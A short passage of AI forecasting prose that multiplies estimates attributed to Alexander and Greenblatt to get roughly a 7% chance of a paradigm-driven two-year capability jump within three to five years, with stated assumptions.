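Multiplying Alexander's 25% by the 29% derived from Greenblatt's figures gives about a 7% chance that a new paradigm brings a two-year jump within the next three to five years. Using the other estimates for a three-year period gives a range of about 1% to 9%. These figures are based on the assumption that a new paradigm takes over as soon as someone invents it. They also exclude a fast takeoff driven by research feedback, which could happen without a jump.
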